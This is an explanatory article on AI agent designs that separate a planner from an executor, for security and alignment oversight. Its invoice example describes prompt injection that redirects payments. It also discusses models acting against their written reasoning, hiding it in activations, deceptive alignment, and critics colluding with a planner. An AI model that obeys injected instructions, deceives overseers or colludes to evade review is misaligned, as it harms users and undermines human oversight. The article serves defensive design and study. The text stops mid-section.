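# Making AI agents act only on written plans: separating the planner from the executor

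## What does it mean for an agent to act only on a written plan?

Separating the planner from the executor means building an AI agent from two components. The planner reasons about a task and writes a plan, but cannot act. The executor takes the actions, and may be a language model, a person or an ordinary program. In the strict form of the design, it is a separated executor, which receives only the written plan from the planner, not the material the planner read or the reasoning behind the plan. The plan is then a text bottleneck, a point where all information must pass through written text of limited length. Anyone checking how the planner's reasoning shaped the actions therefore only has to read the plan.

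Security engineers use the design to stop attackers from steering an agent with instructions planted in emails and web pages. AI alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, use it because the planner itself might have the wrong aims, and an overseer can inspect a written plan.

### Agents, tools and prompt injection

On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model the agent's "scaffolding". When the model writes a request for a tool in the right format, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the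 text the model reads before it writes the next token.

Suppose a small firm has such an agent, and its bookkeeper types, "Read the invoice that Northgate Paper emailed today and pay it." In the usual design, a single model does the whole job in a loop. It writes a call to search the mailbox, reads the email, opens the attachment, reads the invoice and writes a call to the bank. Between calls it may write, "The total is £1,840 and it is due on Friday, so I should pay now." This is its chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer or action. The request, the email, the invoice, the reasoning and the record of earlier calls all go into one context, and the model chooses each action using all of it.

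A criminal can exploit this by sending an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and payment should go to a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent may then obey. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to language models having no inherent distinction between data and instructions. A model only predicts the next token from the text it is given. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by marking which part of a query is data. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, and advises designers to rely more on non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

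The invoice attack is realistic. *A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice-processing assistant that reads a hidden instruction and replaces the vendor's account number with the attacker's. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, but the file contains a message demanding a transfer to another account first. The agent attempts the transfer, and a separate policy check blocks it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found real phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Later the same month, the email security company Sublime Security described an invoice fraud campaign that included prompt injection aimed at email agents.

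Now split the agent in two. The bookkeeper's request goes to a planner that has no connection to the mailbox or the bank. It writes:

1. Find today's email from Northgate Paper and open the attached invoice.
2. Read the amount due.
3. If the amount is below £2,000, pay it to the account already on file for Northgate Paper. Otherwise stop and ask the bookkeeper.

The executor carries out these lines. It still reads the criminal's white text, but the plan fixed where the money goes before anyone opened the invoice.

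### The independence condition

Let P be the plan and A the action. Let H be the planner's hidden state: everything on the planner's side that is not in the plan, including documents it read, reasoning it did not pass on, and the activations (the numbers inside the network) at the time of writing. The executor acts only on the plan when

**p(A | P, H) = p(A | P)**

The left-hand side is the probability of an action given the plan and the planner's hidden state, and the right-hand side is the probability of the same action given the plan alone. If the two are equal, looking inside the planner doesn't help someone who already has the plan predict the action. The planner still influences the action, but only through the plan (H → P → A). A planner with a hidden preference for some other supplier can affect the payment only by changing the words of the plan.

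*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth et al., 2024) applies the same structure to a language model, where H is a question, P is written reasoning and A is an answer. The step that predicts the answer receives the reasoning but not the question.

An executor with nothing but the plan could not pay the Northgate invoice, because the plan does not contain the amount. Practical systems therefore pass the executor more. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), each call to the executor supplies the goal, the current observation, the complete plan, the history of execution so far and the grammar of permitted actions, and the executor returns one action. Write Oₜ for everything other than the plan that the executor has received by step t. The realistic condition is

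**p(Aₜ | P, Oₜ, H) = p(Aₜ | P, Oₜ)**

This assurance is weaker than it looks because the action now depends on the invoice as well as the plan, so an overseer who reads only the plan cannot always predict the action. The planner can also use the observations as a second channel. If it can save a file in a folder that the executor later opens, it can pass on a message outside the plan, and the equation still holds because the message is part of Oₜ. A designer who wants the plan to be the only channel has to stop the planner from writing anywhere the executor reads. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with enforced roles, restricts its planner this way. The planner cannot run commands or change the workspace, and must send its plan through a messaging tool. The executor has only a brief summary of the task but may ask the planner for clarification, so an overseer would have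 to read the whole exchange.

### Why a chain of thought does not meet the condition

An ordinary agent also writes a chain of thought before it acts, but the model that acts has access to more than that text. When the single-model agent calls the bank, its context still holds the request and the invoice, and the activations from reading them are still available, so its action can depend on them directly. Viteri and colleagues point out that nothing prevents such a model from bypassing its written reasoning entirely. The invoice agent could write "I will pay the account on file" and then pay the account in the white text.

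Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often written reasoning constrains what follows. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step (for instance, changing a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. On grade-school mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the altered step to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. In 94.5%, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the share of wrong answers rose to 40.9%, and for numerical alterations on that set's multi-step arithmetic problems it was 64.5%. How often the AI grader judged that the model had silently bypassed an error rather than openly corrected it varied considerably with the grader's instructions, but the share of wrong answers did not.

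So the text matters more when the task is hard for the model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so any long enough series of reasoning steps has to go through the written tokens at some point. Difficult work therefore requires the model to write down some of its reasoning. The chain of thought is a poor safeguard for the invoice, though, because copying one account number in place of another takes hardly any computation. Korbak and colleagues also warn that the written part may contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more without it.

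### Degrees of separation

Designs differ in how much information can pass from reasoning to action without being written in the plan. A model that reasons and acts in the same context has no separation between the two.

A first real step is to run the same model again in a fresh context that contains only the plan. In work by Viteri and colleagues, for example, a single network writes the reasoning and then predicts the answer with the question removed. The second run doesn't have the old context or its activations, but it has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and therefore the same habits and quirks. So a phrase that looks innocent to a human reader might mean something more to a second copy of the model that wrote it.

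Using a different model as executor removes much of this shared background. The system in *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which aims to keep agents from mishandling private data, allows the planning and execution agents to come from different model families. But a capable executor also uses its own judgment, so it may not follow the plan even when it is fully separate from the planner. In *PrivacyFlow*, the executor treats the approved plan as guidance so that it can handle details the plan does not cover, and it can deviate from a correct plan.

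An ordinary program exercises no judgment of its own. *Plover* (2026) describes a system that operates graphical interfaces, in which the executor offers only fixed operations such as pointer movements, typing, scrolling and waiting. This keeps the logic of the task in the plan, where a user can see it. The planner must therefore spell everything out. For example, a program can't look up "the account on file" until the planner specifies which table to look in. A human executor is hard to place in this ranking, because a person shares no weights with the planner but brings more independent judgment than any program.

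All of this assumes that the planner cannot act. A prompt telling it not to act achieves little if it is still connected to the tools. Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, argues that such safety instructions fail when the model fails, because they exist only inside it. Fokou instead runs the reasoning component as a separate process that cannot execute anything, and puts an independent validator between that process and the code that acts.

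### Load-bearing, complete, legible, honest

The claim that an agent acts only on the plan is different from the claim that we can tell from the plan what the agent is trying to do. The two are easy to confuse, but four separate properties lie between them.

A text is load-bearing when the result depends on it, so that changing the text changes the result. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) has a measure of this for chains of thought, the load-bearing gap:

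**Δ = succ(π) − succ(π with its reasoning replaced)**

Here π is the model and succ is its accuracy. If accuracy stays about the same after the replacement, the original text contributed little. One could test the invoice plan similarly, by substituting a plan for an unrelated task and counting how often Northgate still gets its £1,840. The architecture can enforce this property by withholding everything else from the executor. The equation alone is not enough, because an executor that ignored the plan would also satisfy it. The plan has to be the executor's only source of knowledge about the task. An executor that also receives the goal, as in *Plan-and-Patch*, might pay the invoice without a plan.

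A plan is complete when it leaves no decisions to the executor. The planner's prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) requires a "decision-complete" plan, so that the executor needs "ZERO judgment calls". An executor's actions may depend on the plan "Pay Northgate Paper what we owe them", but that plan is far from complete. The executor must still work out which invoices count and which account to use, and that reasoning does not appear in the plan. Using a program that halts at the first unspecified detail comes closer to enforcing completeness than requesting it in a prompt.

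A plan is legible if a human or AI reviewer can correctly understand it. A complete plan may still be hundreds of lines of code that the bookkeeper cannot follow, and the independence condition does not require P to be in ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues think models could conceivably use tokens whose meanings people cannot decode, although training on human text makes models write much as people do by default.

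A plan can be load-bearing, complete and legible and still be dishonest about its purpose. For example, "Pay £1,840 to account 5521 for the March paper delivery" is fraud if account 5521 belongs to an accomplice. The architecture cannot by itself rule this out, because it controls how the plan is turned into action but not how the planner came to write it.

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner can record its plan truthfully and still be wrong about what the user wanted. The planner in this experiment has no tools. For each step it submits a short "contract" containing a goal of at most 100 words, a verbatim quotation from the user and limits on scope. A smaller model checks the contract against the user's words and writes the tool call. The system was given 96 computer-administration requests, many of them ambiguous about which items the user meant. It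 changed something in 64 runs, and in 29 of those it changed an item the user had not authorized. In each of those 29 runs, a contract had named the wrong item before the change. The planner had misread the request and accurately described its misreading, and the smaller model could not inspect the environment to check it. The experiment tested only cooperative models, so these figures don't measure how the system would perform with a planner that was trying to mislead it.

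### Two threat models

Whether dishonesty is a concern depends on who the adversary is. A component is trusted if the safety argument relies on it behaving as intended, and untrusted otherwise. A trusted component may still be unreliable. Wang and colleagues call their smaller model trusted because they assume it tries to follow the user, though they expect it to make mistakes.

Security work mostly assumes that the user and the planner are trustworthy but that outside content, such as an invoice, may contain an attacker's instructions. A plan-then-execute agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside content, so injected text cannot add an action to the plan, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues explain in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Injected text can still corrupt the material that a planned action handles, such as the body of an email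 the agent already planned to send, and the pattern offers no defence if the user pastes the attacker's text into the request itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a version in which the planning model writes a Python program, while a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and cannot influence the sequence of actions. This kind of protection does not require a human to read the plan.

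When the planner is untrusted, the main reason to have a written plan is that it can be read. Fokou takes this assumption furthest, treating the reasoning component as fully untrusted and assuming nothing about its safety training. Fokou is mainly concerned with planners that an attacker has compromised. In alignment, the concern is a planner whose aims differ from those its developers intended, even without an attacker. Making such a planner commit to a plan before it reads any tool output doesn't help, because its intentions may be bad from the start. It might as well read the output first, as in the system of Wang and colleagues, where the planner reads all tool output and writes a new contract for every step. They note that this reverses the usual security arrangement, where the model that reads untrusted data has no tools and the model that plans is trusted.

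One attack can move a system from the first situation into the second. If the planner in the invoice example reads the invoice before writing the plan, the criminal's account number may end up in step 3, and an executor that follows the plan exactly will pay the criminal.

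## Why did alignment researchers want to separate reasoning from action?

The alignment version of the design started with a worry about how developers train AI, not with agents or tools. Developers mostly reward a system for good results and leave the training process to find whatever reasoning produces them. Whether the system is trying to do what they want depends on that reasoning, which they can't see. By 2018 the non-profit Ought, led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, was working on an alternative: building the reasoning out of steps small enough for a person to read and endorse each one. A bad outcome would then require a chain of steps that people had approved. Ought considered this a better starting point, though far from a guarantee.

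### Factored cognition

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time for some research and a few calculations, but not for learning an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each and return their answers at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each of those assistants also has 100 assistants, the group has 10,101 members (1 + 100 + 10,000). Together they do about 2,500 hours of thinking, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

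Factored cognition means solving a task in this way, by splitting it into subtasks that workers can do without seeing the whole. Let H(Q; a₁, …, aₖ) be the answer a worker gives to question Q after reading answers to k subquestions, Q₁ to Qₖ, that the worker chose. Then

**A₀(Q) = H(Q)**

**Aₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q; Aₙ(Q₁), …, Aₙ(Qₖ))**

A₀ is a worker alone, A₁ is a worker with one layer of assistants, and so on. The factored cognition hypothesis is that for essentially every important task, a large enough tree of workers can match one person working on the whole task for as long as it takes. A stronger version is that the quality of the tree's work keeps rising as the tree grows, until it outperforms any other systematic way of solving problems. Ought treated both versions as open questions.

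A toy problem shows how the idea works. It is a small version of a problem that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used to test the idea on machines in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A table sends each number from 1 to 6 to another number: 1→4, 2→6, 3→5, 4→2, 5→1, 6→3. Workers must find where 1 ends up after five moves. They can look up single moves but never see the whole table.

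1. The first worker asks a second, "Where does 1 end up after two moves?" The second worker looks up 1→4 and 4→2, and answers 2.
2. The first worker asks a third, "Where does 2 end up after two moves?" The third worker looks up 2→6 and 6→3, and answers 3.
3. The first worker looks up the one remaining move, 3→5, and answers 5.

The second worker doesn't know that the real question involves five moves, and the third doesn't know where the 2 came from. Because each worker roughly halves the problem, five layers of workers are enough for 63 moves.

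Questions people care about are messier. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a tree might compare two designs for a public transit system. The first worker asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The worker given the cost question asks about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the worker given construction looks for comparable projects. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much disruption now is worth accepting for a cheaper system later. No outside measure of the right answer exists, and the tree's values come from the people who split the questions and combine the answers.

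Plain text limits what workers can pass to each other. A worker asking why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car can't paste the whole novel into the question. So Ought let workers pass pointers, which are references to a longer document that the next worker can open piece by piece. Ought still saw safety advantages in keeping messages short, and it gave each subquestion to a different person so that nobody could build up an understanding of the problem that wasn't written down.

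### What training throws away

A tree with thousands of workers per question is too expensive to run, and each extra layer multiplies the cost. Paul Christiano's answer was to train a model to imitate the tree, one layer at a time. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, four processes run in parallel:

1. An expert, H, splits questions into subquestions, a model, X, answers those, and H combines the results.
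2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H splits and combines.
3. H′ works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, in one go.

At first, X answers at random, and the expert can answer only the easy questions alone. X learns to copy those answers, so the expert can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. This process is called iterated amplification. Its key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than a single copy. The gain can be small, since X can still learn from a team that is 10% better than one copy.

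Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy tasks, including the number-table problem and finding the shortest path through a network. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. However, the expert was a hand-coded algorithm. The experiments show that the training process is stable when the splitting works, but Christiano and colleagues say they give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

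A bigger problem for oversight is that training discards the tree. The finished model answers in one go, generally using a method that doesn't mirror the decomposition it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But an overseer who could have read the tree can't read the network that replaced it. Ought expected the training step to need other safeguards, such as tools for inspecting the network's internals.

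The alternative is to keep the decomposition in place while the system runs. In a later tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought distinguished process-based systems from outcome-based ones. A process-based system follows a decomposition that people can understand, and they supervise each step. Developers optimize an outcome-based system as a whole by supervising the final result. Ought also tried decomposition with people. In one case, programmers worked in a relay from each other's written notes.

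### Externalized reasoning oversight

By 2022, language models were writing out their own reasoning steps. Prompting them to work through problems step by step had helped raise the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to 50.3%. Tamera Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight, which meant making a language model think out loud and judging its reasoning as well as its answer. An overseer who reads the reasoning might catch a model working out why it should deceive its developers while its outputs still look fine, rather than having to wait for a bad output.

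The proposal had three parts. First, researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, meaning that it actually produced the answer. Testers can change a step in the text and see what happens to the answer, as Jia and Mu later did. Second, researchers would need to build models that pass these tests. Lanham suggested giving a model fewer layers, so it could do less reasoning between one written token and the next. Another suggestion was to train a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal state halfway through, and to penalize the model whenever the guess was right. Third, automated tools would scan the reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking and block the output if they found any, or developers would fine-tune the model to reason acceptably.

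A sceptic asked what would stop a model from rationalizing. People do it even when they are alone, justifying a decision they have already made for other reasons. Lanham hoped the tests would expose reasoning that had no effect on the conclusion, and added that architecture might help too. For example, DeepMind's selection-inference method splits the reasoning across several contexts, which might make a long stretch of motivated reasoning less likely.

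Stuhlmüller replied that Ought was making a similar bet and wanted reasoners that were both competitive, meaning at least as good as systems trained end to end, and authentic. In an authentic reasoner, the reasoning is legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. Causal responsibility makes a text load-bearing. Complete here means that the text includes all of the reasoning. A payment plan that leaves the executor no decisions can still be incomplete in this sense if it omits the planner's reason for choosing the account.

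Lanham's proposal left open whether developers would train the whole chain of reasoning on its final result. Ought wanted to avoid such training and to break the reasoning into steps that do not share the larger context. Stuhlmüller argued that this approach enforces completeness and causal responsibility, and that it scales to harder tasks than one ever-growing chain of thought does.

One of Ought's test tasks was to determine whether a scientific paper reported using a placebo and, if so, what it was. Suppose one call to a model reads the paper and copies out the relevant paragraphs, and a second call gets only those paragraphs and the question. Anything in the paper that the first call leaves out, such as who paid for the trial, can't influence the second. If the first call copies the wrong paragraphs, the answer will usually be wrong. Ought recorded the inputs and outputs of every such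 call, so a person could look for the step where an answer went wrong.

The separation forces everything that passes between steps into the text, but a model can still reason within a step without writing it down. Smaller steps and smaller models leave less room for that, which is one reason Ought favoured them. Separation also does not make the text legible, and legibility is the one condition Stuhlmüller did not say it would enforce.

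The main worry at the time was that systems that had to write out their reasoning might not be competitive. Many decisions are easier to make than to justify, and a system that controls a fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain each adjustment in words. The loss would be much smaller in mathematics and programming, because people already do that work in writing. Supporters hoped that enough of the economy resembles programming for these systems to stay competitive.

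### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed separating planning from acting. According to Drexler, much of the discussion of AI risk assumes a unitary agent, a single system that has its own goals, makes plans that may be secret, and carries them out itself. His alternative, an open agency, divides up that work. People supply a goal as a prompt, and generative models respond with many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other models compare and criticize the plans to help people choose one. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan as a series of bounded tasks, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan.

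Travel planning is an everyday example, in which the bounded task is making the reservations. Drexler has larger projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which require many skills over months or years. A single agent may do well at driving a car or playing a board game.

In this model the plan has to be readable, at least to machines, because other systems must act on it. Drexler adds that people may be able to read it too, "with caveats", and that critics can reject a plan for being poorly explained. He requires less than Lanham and Stuhlmüller did. The models that draft proposals could communicate in ways nobody can follow, as long as the plan they submit holds up under scrutiny. That makes the open agency the closest of these proposals to an agent with a separate planner and executor.

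Drexler's model also drops Ought's requirement that every worker be small. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so an arbitrarily capable AI system could fill any or all of the roles.

### Would the parts collude?

If very capable models fill every role, a critic might share the planner's hidden aim and collude with it. The critic could then approve a harmful plan, and the division of roles would protect nobody. Many alignment researchers thought that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one, but Drexler argued that collusion depends on conditions that designers control.

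| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| A few actors | Many actors |
| A scheme that survives defectors | A scheme that one defector can ruin |
| Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | One-off decisions and little visibility |
| Common knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of the situation |

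Designers have ordinary engineering reasons to choose the right-hand column. Competing proposers give better answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that keeps no memory between problems behaves more predictably. If the deception works only when no critic reports it, a single report can end it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, was not persuaded. He replied that if twenty entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can prevent it, since the entities may find a strategy that the designers missed. Drexler answered that dismissing the whole approach would require something like a theorem. Drexler's claim was only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and examples of others that fail don't refute it.

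Drexler's logic is right, but it only gives a designer reasons for hope and a list of things to try. It doesn't show that any particular system is safe. A planner and executor on their own fall mostly in the left-hand column. There are only two of them, they are often built on the same model, and they may exchange messages many times during a task. Drexler accepts that copies of a model will give the same answer to the same input, deceptive or not, and advises treating them as a single source of information in some settings. Adding independent critics would help. So would using an ordinary program as the executor, because a program has no aims and so couldn't collude with the planner.

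### The argument these proposals share

Ought, Lanham and Drexler were designing different things, but their proposals rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Capable AI is dangerous mainly because it may reason towards actions that its overseers would reject if they saw the reasoning.
2. If the parts of a system communicate only through text, any reasoning that spans several parts has to appear in the text.
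3. No single part can do serious harm through reasoning that it keeps to itself.
4. Overseers can read the text and recognize what they would reject.
5. A system divided in this way works well enough that people will choose to use it.

Therefore overseers can stop dangerous reasoning before it turns into action, at a price that developers will pay.

Architecture can secure only the second premise. The fifth depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, or on some weaker version of it. Ought supports the third by keeping the parts small, whereas Drexler allows large parts and relies on critics, budgets and the difficulty of colluding. An agent with one planner and one executor has neither safeguard by default, because its planner sees the whole task and can reason about it without a time limit.

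### Deception between the parts

A system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is. Suppose someone uses a tree of workers to steal from the firm in the invoice example. One worker lists the suppliers whose bank details changed this month. Another finds the largest payment that goes through without a second signature, and a third looks up when the finance manager is on holiday. Each task is ordinary office work, so a reviewer who checked the workers one at a time would approve all three.

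The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically by analysing its internal workings, without waiting for examples. In a 2026 ARC post, a personal account, one of its researchers describes this as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. An "extremely bad" way to do this, according to the post, is to check the neurons one by one and conclude that the network is honest because no single neuron can be deceptively aligned (that is, appear to share its developers' aims while pursuing others). This fails because deceptive alignment, like all cognition, depends on how the components interact. The pieces must therefore be both simple and unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome. One way to make this precise is to require that the pieces be independent of each other. Neurons don't meet that requirement because their behaviour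 is correlated.

Supporters of factored cognition can accept all of this. They claim only that a careful designer can combine readable parts into a readable whole, as engineers do with other very large systems, not that every combination is readable. Unlike neurons in a network, the workers in a tree also interact in writing. In the theft example, a reviewer will see what the three questions were for by reading the page of the worker who asked them and combined the answers. But the overseer has to read the connections as well as the parts, and Ought's two-layer tree has 10,100 connections, each with a question and an answer.

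An agent with a single planner does fairly well here because its one main connection is the plan, which the overseer can read in full. It does worse on independence if the planner and the executor run on the same model.

### Too weak to matter, or too strong to trust

In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a different criticism, aimed at an earlier form of Drexler's proposal that divided AI into separate services. He wrote it as a conversation with an imaginary Drexler and warned that it might misrepresent the real one. Soares argued that either the separate parts fail to capture what is central to intelligence, and so are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem.

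This reflects Soares's expectation that AI capabilities will at some point generalize abruptly to new domains, and that alignment won't generalize with them. A part that behaved well throughout testing could then stop behaving well. Soares also expected someone else to build an undivided system that would "end the world" before people using divided systems could prevent it.

Ought's work depends on the first half of the dilemma being false. If the factored cognition hypothesis is true, weak parts can make up a strong whole, just as an organization can do what none of its members could. Whether it is true is an empirical question, and Ought did not expect to avoid end-to-end training completely. It thought that even reducing such training would help, since smaller parts have less room for extensive knowledge that their overseers can't see.

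Drexler's later model allows a planner of any ability, and Soares would be right to say that such a planner contains the alignment problem. But the structure limits what a misaligned planner can do. It can only submit a plan, which has to get past critics and a human decision before other systems carry it out, in small, reversible stages where possible. In some designs, software also checks each proposal against a formal specification that people wrote in advance. The checker then determines which solutions are acceptable, and the planner's ingenuity affects only how quickly one is found. Much of the difficulty moves into writing the specification, which has to cover everything people care about in the result.

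None of this answers the worry that somebody else might build an undivided system first. Soares judged that Drexler's approach avoids the central problem instead of solving it. A supporter could agree and still want it as a stopgap while researchers look for a solution.

Separating the planner from the executor leaves a system more exposed to the second half of the dilemma than any of these proposals do. It keeps one large reasoner and, unless the designer adds critics, places only a written plan between that reasoner and the world. Safety then depends entirely on what a reader can learn from the plan, which can be dangerous no matter who carries it out.

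## Can hard problems be solved by workers who see only written notes?

Ought began testing the factored cognition hypothesis on human volunteers in 2018, because language models could not yet do the work.

### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a programming relay for Ought. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who had worked with Christiano on iterated amplification. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

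The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of the work took over the document and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the correct answer. Every player could read the original problem, and nobody had to split it into parts, so players were less isolated than workers in Ought's trees would be. The relay tested whether people can continue earlier workers' progress using only what those workers wrote down.

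The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. Ought thought that one of these players, working alone, would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Four out of 40 is a low rate, but the volunteers spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, which a slower programmer might have needed without any handovers. One chain solved its problem in three turns, and another, after 13 attempts, had an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

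Players spent much of the lost time reading. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. On one problem about prime numbers, the notes became so messy that later players spent their turns tidying them.

The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, and one line recorded the first digit wrongly. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure. Each player had ten minutes, which was enough time to add code but not to find a mistake in such a large and complex program.

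Work went best when the notes set out a step that the next player could take without understanding the rest. On one problem, that step was writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing its purpose. Ought (2018) listed other habits that seemed to help: restating the problem in simpler terms for the next player, writing tests for parts of the solution, and marking which tasks were ready to start and which were still too vague. Players usually needed several turns to learn that leaving the work well organized mattered more than making more progress on the problem.

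Ought did not time comparable programmers solving the same problems alone, so we can't tell from the relay how much the handovers hurt performance. Some players could not have solved the problems under any conditions. Most worked on only a few problems, often with strangers, and had little chance to develop shared methods. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working normally, and it did not continue the project.

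A better-controlled experiment with video games was more encouraging. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each of ten unfamiliar games, then edited the message they had inherited and passed it on. In most games the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly as many lives. Players had a reason to write well, because their pay depended partly on how the next person did. They could also test a note about which blocks were deadly by touching one, whereas a wrong line of code may cause no visible problem for hours.

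### Trees of readers

Ought's Mosaic software enforced the tree structure that the relay left out. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people held seven one-hour sessions, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A question that one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when worked through as a tree, so the groups finished only a few. In most sessions, people had about 90 seconds for each question in the tree. Ought came to think that this time limit made the problems unnecessarily hard, and that limiting how many characters people could read and write would be better.

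In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers this way, partly because any interesting task needed an enormous tree, and asked them to judge answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who could read at most 650 characters and had to decide which of two experts was answering honestly about a music review. Both experts had read the review, and one was trying to mislead the judge, though neither could falsify a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge had to decide, by the same process, which expert's reply was honest. These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months and involved 42 subquestions and 22 people without reaching a verdict. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

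Ought (2020) then published results for a simpler design. Experts wrote short arguments for true and false claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, and other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step of an argument, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. With two-level arguments, the judges accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of the 11 were true. But they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Accuracy was 69% with thresholds that Ought chose after seeing the data, but only 55%, barely better than guessing, under another reasonable setting.

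One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have realized the reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered and no short quotation captured them. An overseer who reads a plan without the documents behind it could make a similar mistake.

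### Splitting questions for a language model

By 2023, language models could take the volunteers' place. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tried a small version of Ought's tree with a model from the Claude 1.3 family, which is now very old. Suppose the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed, and answers each in a separate context that contains nothing else. In a final call, the model sees the original question, the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an answer.

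They compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought, and with a version in which the model wrote the subquestions and answers in a single context. The test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They inserted mistakes into the written reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed, much as Jia and Mu did later. They also tried adding a user remark suggesting a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
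|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the model's answer depend more on the written text. They also kept out most of the user's influence, because the calls that answered subquestions never saw the user's remark. Some influence remained because the final call did see it. Separation also lowered accuracy. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, and compared with that baseline, the separated version kept only about a third of the benefit of written reasoning. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original context, got no useful answer, and then asked it again.

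### Agents that continue from notes

Agents now hand work over routinely. When a task outgrows a model's context, the model often writes a summary and continues from that. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much such handovers hurt performance, using the kind of comparison that Ought's relay lacked. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent must set two dials to match what the lamps show and press two buttons in the right order before time runs out. Each attempt, or life, earns a score from 0 to 5.

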